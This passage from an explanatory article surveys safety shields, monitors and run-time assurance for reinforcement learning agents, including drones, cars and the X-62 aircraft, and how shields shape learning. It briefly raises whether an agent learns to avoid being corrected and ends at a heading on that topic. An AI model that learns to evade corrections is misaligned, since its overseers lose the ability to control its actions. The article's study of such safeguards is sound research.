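The last two methods derive h from the equations of motion and assume no limits on the control inputs. The backup method identified the safe set fairly accurately, but it had more collisions than expected from its false safe rate. Wang and colleagues suspect that a smooth approximation they used to simplify the filter introduced errors.

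The theorems behind these methods are sound, but not all of their assumptions held for this car. A barrier function guarantees safety only if, at every state in the safe set, the machine can carry out some command that satisfies the inequality. Neural networks trained to approximate a safety function kept the car safe in at least 99% of runs, but such a network has no safety guarantee until someone verifies it separately.

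### A proof and a monitor

Nathan Fulton and André Platzer used a theorem prover in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018). Their method, justified speculative control, starts with a model that combines the controller's possible actions with differential equations for the resulting motion. The model gives a condition under which each action is allowed, and the prover checks a proof that any controller obeying these conditions is safe.

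For the car approaching a wall, such a condition might allow acceleration only if

d ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

where A is the highest acceleration, B the braking power and ε the longest time between decisions. The first term is the distance needed to stop from the current speed. The second covers the distance travelled before the next decision and the extra braking distance due to the higher speed. With A = B = 1, ε = 0.1 and v = 2, the car may accelerate if it is at least 2.41 metres from the wall. The proof covers every distance and speed, and all positive values of A, B and ε, so there is no need to divide anything into cells. However, an expert often has to help the prover by supplying a key fact, in this case that the car always keeps at least v²/(2B) metres from the wall.

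The proof applies only if the real world behaves like the model, so the method also checks this at run time. One monitor tests whether the agent's proposed action meets the conditions. Another compares each new measurement with the model's predictions. For example, full braking should reduce the car's speed by 0.1 metres per second in a tenth of a second. If the road is icy and the speed falls by only 0.05, the measurement doesn't fit the model.

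As long as the observations fit the model, the agent chooses only among the verified actions, and the safety theorem holds both during and after training. When they stop fitting, the agent may "speculate" by trying any action. This resembles a safety game's paradise state, but Fulton and Platzer also turn the monitor into a measure of how far reality has departed from the model. The agent can learn to reduce this measure, which leads it back to conditions that the proof covers.

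Nothing guarantees that the agent will get back safely. On the icy road, the car needs 4 metres instead of 2 to stop from 2 metres per second, and the monitor detects the ice only after the car has started to brake. If the car is 3 metres from the wall at that point, it can no longer stop in time.

### Logic inside the policy

All these designs either allow an action or change it. Probabilistic logic shields instead make unsafe actions less likely. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023), Wen-Chi Yang and colleagues have the designer write rules in a logic language that can handle uncertainty. A rule might state that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash. Sensors supply probabilities, such as a 60% chance of an obstacle ahead, and the program calculates how likely each action is to be safe. The shield then multiplies the policy's probability for each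 action by this estimate and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π⁺(a|s) = π(a|s) · P(safe|s, a) / Σ π(a′|s) · P(safe|s, a′)

Suppose the policy would accelerate 80% of the time, the chance of an obstacle is 60%, and braking is safe with probability 0.95. Accelerating is then safe with probability 0.4.

| Action | Original policy | Chance of being safe | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|
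| Accelerate | 80% | 40% | 63% |
| Brake | 20% | 95% | 37% |

The overall chance of a safe action rises from 51% to about 60%. Reweighting cannot lower this estimated chance, because it shifts probability towards the safer actions. But in this example the car still accelerates nearly two-thirds of the time. The shield rules out an action only if its estimated chance of being safe is zero.

In return, the policy becomes easier to train. Reinforcement learning algorithms often improve a neural network by calculating how a small change in its parameters would affect the result. A filter that replaces unsafe actions can interrupt this calculation, since a small change in the policy may have no effect on the action the filter chooses. The reweighting formula changes smoothly, so the algorithm can calculate how each parameter affects the shielded policy. Yang and colleagues also add a training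 penalty that increases as the policy's estimated safety decreases. In their experiments, which included Pac-Man and car racing games, their method produced safer policies with higher rewards than other shielding methods.

A probabilistic logic shield also makes better use of uncertain sensors. A conventional shield has to decide whether a 60% chance of an obstacle counts as an obstacle, and may be wrong either way, while a probabilistic logic shield uses the probability directly. However, its safety depends on how accurate those probabilities are, and no set of rules can guarantee safety when an action has only a 60% chance of being safe. It is therefore better suited to tasks where some mistakes during learning are acceptable.

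### Tests on real aircraft

Learned policies have already flown the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter that a computer can control. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how a team in a US defence research programme trained a neural network to fly it within six months. However, the most detailed results for a safety filter on this aircraft come from flights with a human pilot.

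Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter called Guardrails in five flights in September 2024. Its backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. The filter simulates this turn from the current state and calculates h, the smallest safety margin along the way. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

command = (1 − λ) · pilot + λ · backup, where λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0

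λ is close to zero far from any limit, where the pilot has control, and reaches 1 at the edge of the safe set, where the backup takes over completely. The constant β determines how early the blending begins. A standard barrier function based on a backup manoeuvre would also require calculating how every small change in the current state affects the whole manoeuvre. Blending avoids this calculation, which takes a lot of computation for an aircraft model with eight variables.

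The pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb above that range and then descend below it. The aircraft stayed within both limits. In another test, the filter had to keep the load on the pilot between 0.2 and 4 times the force of gravity. The filter never commanded a load outside that range, but the measured load briefly exceeded the limits by a fraction of a g.

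Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes and attribute the excess load to the delay between a command and the aircraft's response. But their simplified model rules out such an overshoot when the command stays within the limits. The overshoot was small and harmless here, but a designer who needed a strict limit would have to set the filter's limit somewhat lower.

A pilot trying to defeat the filter is a reasonable substitute for an unreliable policy, because the safety argument doesn't depend on who or what is flying. A learned policy might still issue combinations of commands that a pilot would not. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes simulations in which a barrier-function filter supervised a neural network trained by reinforcement learning on a detailed model of the VISTA. The filter prevented violations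 after the researchers tuned its parameters.

By 2022, engineers had also flown a collision-avoidance neural network with run-time assurance. Such networks can have faults that are hard to find by testing alone. Cofer (2023) reports on a formal analysis of one from Boeing. The network always turned away from the other aircraft when the two were flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, but it did not always turn away when the other aircraft was approaching and had reached the minimum distance.

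*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a planned flight test that would combine a software safety layer with other precautions. A neural network would keep one aircraft in formation with another, while run-time assurance would prevent collisions between them and a minimum altitude would keep them clear of the ground. The aircraft would fly only in good visibility, with a human pilot on board the network's aircraft ready to take control at any time.

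## What is left of the guarantee when the model is learned or incomplete?

Few real environments come with an exact model. Engineers may not know the transition probabilities, the sensors may reveal only part of the state, and the labelling function may label a wall as a clear path. Despite these gaps, some shields still enforce the rule with certainty. Others enforce it only with high probability or on average over many environments, and some have only experimental results to support them.

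An absolute shield needs only the model's graph, which records the states that can follow each action, so missing probabilities alone don't affect it. If engineers know the graph and the agent can avoid all risk, the guarantee remains certain. But when the agent has to accept some risk, a shield needs an estimate of that risk to enforce a threshold.

### Using intervals instead of exact probabilities

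Suppose the drone flies north from cell 4A 1,000 times in a simulator, and the wind carries it into the building 100 times. The best single estimate of the risk is 10%, but the true figure could well be 11%. A shield that relies on the estimate may therefore exceed its threshold. A robust shield uses an interval that very probably contains the true value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives an interval that extends on each side of the estimate by

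η = √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

where N is the number of trials and δ is the largest acceptable chance that the interval misses the true value. If the model has 100 uncertain transitions and the engineers want 90% confidence in all of them together, they can set δ = 0.1/100 = 0.001. With a risk limit of 15%, the shield then treats the flight north as follows.

| Trials | Observed risk | Interval | Decision |
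|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0% to 29.5% | block |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3.8% to 16.2% | block |
| 10,000 | 10% | 8.1% to 11.9% | permit |

Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many trials.

To look several steps ahead, the shield changes the dynamic program that calculates the lowest achievable risk:

x_h(s) = min over actions a of the max over P in the intervals of Σ P(s′) · x_{h−1}(s′)

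The agent still picks the safest action, but an opponent now picks the probabilities. The opponent gives the most dangerous next states as much probability as their intervals allow while keeping the total at 1. If every interval contains the true value, the real risk can't be higher than the calculated risk.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) applies this method to agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. The designer has to know the graph and which states are unsafe. With intervals at 90% confidence, there is at least a 90% chance that the actions the shield permits meet the risk threshold, leaving aside risks the agent has already taken. The theorem assumes every state has at least one action that meets the threshold. In a state without one, the shield permits the actions that come closest, and the theorem no longer applies.

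The researchers repeated each experiment 1,000 times. In a Pac-Man game with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of runs with the shield scored better on average than all runs without it, at every dataset size. On a slippery grid with holes, agents with very little data learned to avoid the holes but never reached the goal. More data didn't always help. As the intervals narrowed, more actions passed the same fixed threshold, and in some tasks the shielded version of the original policy got worse.

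The robust shield that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues published in June 2026 combines probability intervals with risk budgets. The agent still assigns a budget to every possible next state, but the average must stay within the current budget even under the worst probabilities in the intervals. The method needs a simulator that can try every action in every state. In the experiments, the researchers sampled each action in each state between 10 and 20,000 times and set the overall confidence at 95%.

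This confidence level is separate from the risk threshold. With a threshold of 5%, the shielded agent breaks the rule in at most 5% of runs if the intervals are right. The 95% confidence level is the chance that they are right. If they are wrong because the samples were misleading, the agent may break the rule more often than the threshold allows for as long as that shield is in use.

Sampling alone also can't prove that an outcome is impossible, since an outcome that hasn't been seen may just be rare. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume that the engineers know either the graph or the smallest probability any real transition can have. Suppose this minimum is 1%. If the lower bounds on the probabilities of the outcomes seen so far add up to 99.2%, any other outcome would have a probability of at most 0.8%, which is below the minimum, so there are no others.

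In the tests, shields built from single estimates often broke the threshold when samples were few or moderate, although their agents earned high rewards. The robust shields met the threshold in every case where they could be built. For a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left the intervals so wide that no robust shield existed. With more samples, rewards under the robust shields came close to those under a shield built from the exact probabilities. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes in each of three training runs, so the proof is better evidence for the guarantee than the measurements.

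### Safe models need risky data

Both methods assume that the data already exist or are safe to collect. The offline datasets came from earlier policies. In three of the four benchmarks, those policies acted at random half the time, so they had already taken the risks. A simulator removes the danger, but its builder has to know how the real environment behaves. If the simulated wind is too gentle, more samples only narrow the intervals around the wrong value.

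A shield needs data to determine whether an action is safe, and an agent without a dataset or simulator can get that data only by taking the action. To rule out a 1% crash risk with 95% confidence, the agent has to take the action about 300 times without crashing (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the risk is 1%, 300 attempts cause three crashes on average.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, addresses the case where the agent knows the graph but not the probabilities. The system recomputes the probability intervals and the shield after every 1,000 training episodes. The designer can choose how the shield treats uncertainty. Suppose an action's risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield blocks the action, so the agent may never learn that the risk is only 12%. An optimistic shield permits it, so the agent may crash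 while learning that the risk is 28%.

The researchers found that a robust shield could stop the agent from exploring large parts of the environment, even where every action was safe. Such a shield treats actions with too little data the same as actions known to be dangerous. They therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of steps and pick at random from all actions, which gives up strict enforcement during training. When they limited the random choices to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

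The default method of estimating intervals has no guarantee for a finite amount of data. Intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality do have one, but in tests they sometimes remained too wide to be useful. The evidence for the default version is therefore empirical. With a 5% risk limit, the final policies were unsafe in no more than 4.5% of episodes in four environments, but in 8.3% in the fifth, where an aircraft has to avoid another. There, the shield usually found no action within the limit and fell back on the actions closest to the safest one.

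Being cautious about uncertainty did not always make the agent safer. Once the agent finds an acceptable route, it collects more data there and the intervals narrow. That route then looks safer than one the agent has hardly tried, so a robust shield may keep the agent on the familiar route even if the other is better.

The shield also needed a long enough lookahead. In one environment, the agent chooses between two roads, each 100 steps long, and the more rewarding road is dangerous. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100, it took the other road and no episodes were unsafe.

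### When the agent cannot observe the full state

A robot in a corridor may not know exactly where it is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) handles this by tracking the set of states the robot might be in. After each action, a program works out which states could follow from any state in the current set, then removes those that don't match the new observation. The shield permits an action only if the robot can still obey the rule from every set that could result.

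Suppose the corridor has a trap in cell 7 and a visible marker in cell 4. The robot starts in cell 1 or 2. It can stand still or move forward, but each move takes it one or two cells.

| Event | Cells the robot might be in |
|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2 |
| First move, no marker seen | 2, 3 |
| Second move, marker seen | 4 |
| Second move, no marker seen | 3, 5 |

If the robot sees the marker after its second move, it can safely move again, because it will end up in cell 5 or 6. If it sees no marker, another move might take it from cell 5 into the trap, so the shield blocks the move. The robot may be in cell 3, where moving is harmless, but nothing it has observed rules out cell 5.

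The calculation needs only the graph. For a rule that allows no risk, it makes no difference whether the robot is in cell 5 with a probability of 90% or 0.1%. Carr and colleagues show that the guarantee stays certain even if the engineers know none of the probabilities. If the rule only requires avoiding bad states, the graph may contain transitions that never occur, as long as it includes every one that does. If the agent must also reach a goal, the graph has to be exact, because a transition that never occurs could make an unreachable goal look reachable. A monitor like Fulton and Platzer's, which compares measurements with the model, can reveal a missing transition, but only once it has occurred.

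To guarantee safety with certainty, the shield gives very unlikely states the same weight as likely ones. In one test, an agent with a limited view had to reach a door while avoiding a faster robot. The shield blocked some moves that had only a tiny chance of a collision, and it improved the agent's reward only slightly. The agent could also use a step to scan the whole grid, which narrowed down where the other robot might be and could make more moves available.

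Carr and colleagues also tested whether an agent trained with the shield could later do without it. In one version, they switched the shield off suddenly after 1,000 episodes. In another, they gradually lowered the probability of applying it from 1 to 0. Each experiment ran for 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode. The table shows the number of violations per experiment, averaged over six tasks.

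| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out | 27 | 5 |

When the shield was switched off suddenly, the agent had not learned to avoid the actions the shield had stopped, a problem Alshiekh and colleagues warned of with post-shields. Fading lets a few unsafe actions through while the shield still stops most of them, so the agent can learn from a small number of penalties. This worked well, but the five remaining violations show that the guarantee ended when the shield was removed. Fading is therefore best suited to rules whose occasional violation is acceptable, or to shields that are stricter than necessary.

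The experiment also included agents that received the set of possible states as an extra input but had no shield. The extra input often helped them learn faster, but they still broke the rule. The set reflects only what has already happened, so the agents still had to learn which actions lead to violations.

### Models learned from scratch

Sometimes engineers don't know the graph either. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that built the whole model from records of an agent moving around slippery grids with pits. The program first reduced each position to what mattered for safety, the type of ground and whether there were pits in the neighbouring cells. It then arranged the recorded sequences in a tree and merged branches whose continuations were statistically similar. The frequencies in the merged tree became the transition probabilities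 of an MDP, from which a standard tool computed a shield. The system repeated this after every 1,000 episodes.

The designer has to decide how to model actions the agent has never tried. Tappler and colleagues treated them as harmless during training, because otherwise the shield would have prevented exploration. For the final shield, they proposed treating them as violations. Treating untried actions as harmless offers no protection against new dangers, and the agents fell into pits in almost every early episode.

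The benefit of the learned shield varied with the environment. In one type of grid, shielded and unshielded agents performed almost the same at the three smallest sizes. At the fourth size, the shielded agents started to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and the unshielded agents took about twice as long. At the two largest sizes, the unshielded agents still didn't reach the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes. In another type of grid, where the pits were farther from the best route, the shield made hardly any difference at any size. No theorem bounds the risk here, because the merging step may combine situations that differ in safety.

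He, León and Belardinelli (2021) had already gone further in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* by learning the model from images. They introduced latent shielding, in which neural networks compress each observation into a short list of numbers and predict how those numbers will change. Another network predicts whether a state breaks the rule. Before each action, the shield samples possible futures and looks for another action if too many contain a predicted violation.

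He et al. tested this on a simple grid world that the agent observed as images. After training, the shield reduced violations per episode from 2.25 to 0.30 on a fixed grid and from 33.7 to 4.5 on grids that changed between episodes, roughly a sevenfold reduction in both cases. Violations during training fell much less, from 2,306 to 1,262 on the fixed grid and from 15,309 to 14,018 on the changing ones, because the networks needed examples of unsafe states to learn from.

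The researchers also had to delay turning on the shield. An untrained network might classify every state as unsafe, and the shield would then stop the agent from collecting the data that could correct the mistake. On the grids, they left the shield off for the first ten episodes and turned it on permanently only after 30. He and colleagues acknowledge that latent shielding loses the formal guarantee, because its safety depends on how accurately the networks represent the environment.

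Starting the agent in a known safe region can recover a guarantee. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) assume that the engineers already have a simple backup controller and a region in which it keeps the system safe forever. The agent starts in this region and learns how the system behaves outside it. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction, which is larger where there are few data.

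As in a Simplex system, the shield checks before each action whether the backup controller could still recover afterwards, which here means returning to the safe region within N steps. The shield predicts a set of possible states for each step and allows the action if these sets stay within the limits and return to the safe region with high enough probability. The sets are larger when the agent acts in unfamiliar conditions, so it has to expand its range gradually as it collects data.

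Goodall and Belardinelli prove a limit on the risk over the whole run by dividing that limit among the steps, as in *RECREG*. They report no constraint violations in tests on simulated control tasks. The guarantee applies once the Gaussian process is well calibrated, provided the system behaves smoothly and outside disturbances stay within known limits. The calculation also approximates each cloud as a normal distribution. The method reduces the prior knowledge required, but its strongest assumption is an initial safe region, and engineers need some knowledge of the system to find one.

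### When the labels are wrong

As with the water tank's stuck level sensor, a correct rule gives the wrong answer if the label is wrong. If a drone's camera fails to detect a glass tower, the labelling function marks its cell as free and the shield lets the drone fly into the tower. A larger model or a more careful proof wouldn't help, because the shield's input is already wrong. If the camera detects a building where there is none, the shield blocks a harmless action.

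Partial observation is easier to handle because the engineers know which information is missing. In the corridor, "no marker" was compatible with cells 3 and 5, and the shield kept both in the set. If the robot had been in cell 4 and the camera had missed the marker, the shield would have removed the true cell from the set. From then on, it could have permitted actions that were dangerous in the robot's real position.

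The remedy is to measure how often the labels are wrong and allow for those errors. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) does this for a robot that walks through rooms full of chairs. A neural network draws boxes around the obstacles, and a planner chooses a path that avoids the boxes. The planner has the same weakness as a shield, because it is safe only if the boxes cover the real obstacles.

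The researchers enlarged the boxes by an amount they calculated with a statistical method called conformal prediction. They collected a set of rooms, for example 400, in which they knew every obstacle's true position. For each room, they found the smallest enlargement that made the boxes cover all the obstacles from every viewpoint. If the designer accepts errors in 15% of new rooms, the robot uses an enlargement that was sufficient in at least 85% of the 400, or 340 rooms. A small extra margin gives 99% confidence that the 400 rooms were not misleading.

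Requiring the boxes to be right from every viewpoint matters because larger boxes change the robot's path. The robot then sees the chairs from new angles, where the network may make new mistakes. Dixit and colleagues compared their method with one that used the average error over all viewpoints. In 100 new simulated rooms, their method kept the share of rooms with a missed obstacle below the chosen limit at every setting they tried, while the averaging method exceeded the limit at every setting.

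Large boxes could leave the robot with nowhere to go, so the system combines the views. If the boxes from each viewpoint cover all the obstacles, a spot outside the boxes in even one view must be free, so the blocked area shrinks as the robot moves. In simulation and on a real four-legged robot, the method improved safety by up to 40% over the alternatives, and the robot completed only slightly fewer tasks.

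The guarantee is an average over rooms. At a limit of 15%, the robot may collide in up to 15 of every 100 new rooms, and we can't tell in advance which ones. The guarantee holds only if the new rooms come from the same distribution as the 400 calibration rooms and the obstacles don't move. For example, it doesn't cover a robot calibrated on chairs when the new room has glass doors or people walking about.

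If a shield also allows some risk, its risk limit adds to the limit on wrong labels. Suppose a shield keeps the risk of a violation below 5% when the labels are right, and the labels are wrong in at most 10% of environments. The overall risk can be as high as 15%, even though the shield's calculated limit is still 5%.

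## What does a shield do to the agent's learning?

A shield's guarantee holds for any policy, but the shield also changes the experience the policy learns from. The agent never sees what a blocked action would have led to, and with a post-shield it sees the results of actions it did not choose. This can speed up learning or slow it down, and it affects whether the agent learns the rule and whether it learns to avoid being corrected.

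### Speed and final reward

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four tasks in 2017.

| Task | Rule | Effect of the shield |
|---|---|---|
| A robot visits marked areas of a grid in order | no crashes and, in one grid, no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | agents tended to learn faster |
| A car drives clockwise around a block | never hit a wall | the agent learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end |
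| The submarine game Seaquest | surface before the oxygen runs out, but not without divers while there is plenty | no change in performance, and no violations |
| The hot-water tank | the limits on the water level and the valve | agents reached the best policy much sooner |

In the smaller grid, an agent trained with a large penalty for unsafe actions instead of a shield learned no faster than an ordinary agent and never reached the maximum reward.

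*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* adds two demonstrations from 2025 with a more modern algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO is a policy-gradient method. It adjusts the policy directly, making an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. In the first demonstration, a drone delivers a package while a second drone may try to hit it. Agents with and without a shield ended up with similar rewards, but the shielded agent reached them in a fraction of the time and never had a collision. The shield handled the hard part of the task, which was evading the other drone.

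In the second demonstration, wind pushed the drone off course with a probability of 5%. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and used risk thresholds of 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions. With a threshold of 0, the agent flew all the way around a building and earned less reward. With 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings but kept slightly farther from the walls than the unshielded agent did. These two agents learned faster and earned more reward than the agents with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

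An agent trained with a shield can get more reward than one trained without it. A shield only removes options, so the best shielded policy can't be better than the best unshielded one. When the shielded agent does better, the unshielded agent must have failed to find its best policy during training, and the shield helped by narrowing the search.

A shield can also give the agent more useful experience. Suppose the goal is 20 steps away and an untrained agent has a 10% chance of crashing at each step, which ends the run. It survives 20 steps in only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of runs, so it rarely has a chance to find the reward. With a shield that prevents crashes, every run lasts long enough. In 2026, Pranger and Könighofer saw this pattern with PPO on their slippery grid next to lava, where shielded agents with risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1% earned high rewards early in training.

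Shields don't always help learning, though. The review warns that a restrictive shield can keep the agent from exploring enough to find the best policy, and notes that experience of unsafe states can help an agent generalise. In the 2025 tests by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, PPO with a shield learned slightly more slowly than plain PPO even in tasks without a tempting dangerous shortcut. Their agent also had to learn to divide up a risk budget, which may account for some of the delay. The shielded agent earned much more reward in every task than Constrained Policy Optimization and a Lagrangian version of PPO, which are also designed for safety.

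### Does learning still converge?

Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge to the best policy on any MDP, given enough experience. Alshiekh and colleagues showed that such algorithms still converge with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP.

Suppose a drone has a building to its east, and the post-shield replaces "east" with "north" there. To the agent, "east" is an action that moves it north in that cell, and the agent can learn this like any other fact about the environment. With a pre-shield, the combined MDP is the original one with the unsafe actions removed.

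One of the argument's two conditions is that if the shield has a memory, the agent must be able to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. In the water tank, for example, the agent's observations must include how long ago the valve moved.

The shield's rule for correcting actions must also stay fixed over time. The rule may choose corrections at random, but the probabilities can depend only on the current state and the action the agent proposed. If the shield replaced "east" with "north" this week and "west" next week, proposing "east" would have no stable consequences for the agent to learn.

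Some useful shields don't meet this second condition while they are changing. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests tightening a shield's threshold when the agent approaches dangerous regions and relaxing it as the agent becomes more proficient. Shields that engineers recompute as they collect data, such as the 2026 robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, also change during training. The convergence argument applies to these designs only once the shield stops changing. It also covers only algorithms that converge without a shield, and deep reinforcement learning with large neural networks generally has no proof of convergence.

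### Who gets the credit for a replaced action?

When a post-shield replaces an action, the agent can learn from the result in more than one way. Suppose the agent proposes "east", the shield flies the drone north instead, and the step earns the usual −0.01. The agent can safely record this reward for "north", the action taken. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to treat "east".

The agent can record a punishment, such as −1, for trying an unsafe action. It then learns that "east" is a bad choice in this cell without hitting the building. But it receives the punishment only in states where it has tried an unsafe action, and a neural network may generalize incorrectly to other states. The final policy may therefore still include unsafe actions.

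Or the agent can credit both "east" and "north" with the reward that "north" earned. It then has no reason to prefer "north". This does no harm while the shield is on, because the shield always replaces "east" with "north". Without the shield, choosing "east" would fly the drone into the building.

With either method, then, the shield has to stay on after training.

A third option is to record nothing for "east". The 2025 review advises tying the reward to the action the shield chose, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the critic, which estimates how good the agent's options are, learn from the executed action. But if the agent starts with too high an estimate for "east", no experience will correct it. Goodall and Belardinelli warn that a policy may get stuck proposing unsafe actions with high estimated rewards unless the designer adds a way to correct this.

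The 2017 grid experiments offer a little evidence on which method works best. In the larger grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment for rejected ones found the optimal path. Ranking three actions lets an agent learn about up to four in one step, the three rejected ones and the shield's replacement. Agents that proposed a single action or received punishments learned worse paths. This is only one small task, however, and punishments have worked better elsewhere.

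### When many commands have the same result

The problem is harder for agents that choose from a continuous range of commands, such as steering angles. For these agents, a safety filter usually replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies how this replacement affects learning.

Suppose the largest safe steering command is 0.5 and the best one is 0.3. If the agent proposes 0.8 or 0.7, the filter changes it to 0.5, and the reward is the same either way. The agent has no indication that steering less would help, so it may never discover 0.3. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

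A designer can connect the filter to the learning algorithm in two ways. The simpler way treats the filter as part of the environment, as in the convergence argument. The critic then learns that all commands above 0.5 are equally good, so its estimates become flat in the region where the policy needs guidance. The other way treats the filter as the last layer of the policy and calculates how a small change in the proposed command would affect the filtered one. Above 0.5, a small change has no effect, so this calculation gives no guidance either.

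Markgraf and colleagues proved that treating the filter as part of the policy and treating it as part of the environment have the same best achievable result. The two designs also produce identical updates for some algorithms, such as A2C, a policy-gradient method whose critic estimates the value of states rather than actions. With TD3, which always chooses the same command in a given state, treating the filter as part of the policy caused several training runs to fail, but treating it as part of the environment did not. The environment design probably avoided these failures because a real critic is never perfectly accurate, so its estimates aren't completely flat and still give the policy some guidance.

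The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = w · (proposed command − executed command)²

With w = 1, the penalty is 0.09 for proposing 0.8 and 0.04 for proposing 0.7. The agent now has a reason to steer less, and once its proposals are within the safe range, it can learn from the ordinary reward to propose 0.3.

Markgraf and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks. With A2C, the penalty greatly improved performance on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor, and slightly improved it on managing a building's energy use. It made results slightly worse on the fourth task, finding the shortest path around obstacles, where safety and reward conflict because the best path runs close to the obstacles. In the pendulum task, a large penalty weight w could reduce performance considerably. With suitable extra terms, TD3 with the filter inside the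 policy did at least as well as TD3 with the filter in the environment, but it needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

Their analysis doesn't cover PPO, which modifies the basic policy-gradient update, but designers who use PPO have adopted a similar remedy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds an "anticipation loss" that pulls the policy towards the filtered commands, so that the filter intervenes less often.

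### What happens when the shield is removed

If punishments teach the agent to avoid unsafe actions, a designer might hope to train it safely with a shield and then remove the shield. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* with a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each snake tries to eat all the apples of its own colour first, or to make the other snake crash into it. At every crossing, the shield calculates the risk of a collision in each corridor over the next several steps and blocks those that are too dangerous.

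The first agent to be trained knew only the distance to the next apple. With its shield on, it won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for an agent without a shield.

They then trained neural-network agents in four ways. One agent had no shield. Another had a strict shield that blocked actions with a risk above 1%. The last two had "informed" shields, which also gave the agent a reward of −100 for every blocked action. The first informed shield blocked actions with a risk above 1%, and the second only those above 50%. Every shielded agent did better than the unshielded one during training.

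After training, Könighofer and colleagues had each agent play 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield. The table shows the number of wins for agents whose rewards encouraged them to take risks by cutting off the other snake.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% threshold | 776 | 919 |
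| Informed shield, 50% threshold | 741 | 925 |

Without a shield, the agent that had trained without one was clearly the best. The punishments helped, but the agents that received them still lost many more games. More cautious agents, which concentrated on eating apples, showed the same pattern. With a shield, all four agents did about equally well. (The differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance.)

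Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the punishments were hard to learn from because the shield blocks an action that might cause a collision several steps later. An unshielded agent experiences the collision itself and can connect it to the moves just before it. A simpler reason may also be that the shield keeps the agent out of dangerous positions, so the agent gets little practice in escaping from them. When the shield is removed, the agent makes a mistake and hasn't learned how to recover.

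The designer therefore has to choose between safe training and a policy that is safe without the shield. Gradually removing the shield, as Carr and colleagues did, is a compromise. If the shield can stay on permanently, the snake results are reassuring, because the shield made up for almost everything the agents had failed to learn.

### Handing back control

A correction can cause problems even when the shield remains in place. Backup controllers and human pilots often take over for several seconds, and the policy then has to continue from a situation it did not create. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, using a simulated drone that flies among other aircraft. The drone receives only partial and sometimes outdated information about them, so its policy has a memory, a set of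 numbers that it updates at every step.

The drone's policy was trained with PPO, and a supervisor took over for 5 to 20 steps in up to half of the training flights. The policy's own commands had no effect during those steps, so the steps were left out of the policy update. This kept the update from reinforcing or discouraging commands that the drone never carried out. The critic still learned from the whole flight.

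This did not solve the problem. The researchers tested each scenario twice, with and without an override. In 15% of these pairs, only the overridden drone later collided with another aircraft, and in 23%, only the overridden drone failed to complete its mission. These figures exclude collisions during the override or in the first 15 steps after it, so they don't simply reflect a supervisor handing back control just before a crash.

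The override changed both the drone's position and the policy's memory. To separate the two effects, Conrad and colleagues copied the memory from an overridden flight into the matching undisturbed flight, leaving the drone's position unchanged. Collisions increased by 4.6%. Erasing the memory after an override made matters worse, because the policy also lost useful information about the traffic.

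The policy failed less often when it also received the command it had proposed at the previous step and a signal showing whether the supervisor had replaced that command. With three network designs that used this information, the two failure rates fell to 4–6% and 7–14%. Long overrides were the most harmful. One 20-step override caused 48% of missions to fail that would otherwise have succeeded, while four five-step overrides caused about 30% to fail.

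These tests used a simplified two-dimensional simulation, and a shield that replaces a single action should cause less disturbance than one that takes over for 20 steps. Still, the results are a reason to give a policy a signal when a shield has corrected it, even though a post-shield can work without one.

### Learning to avoid correction

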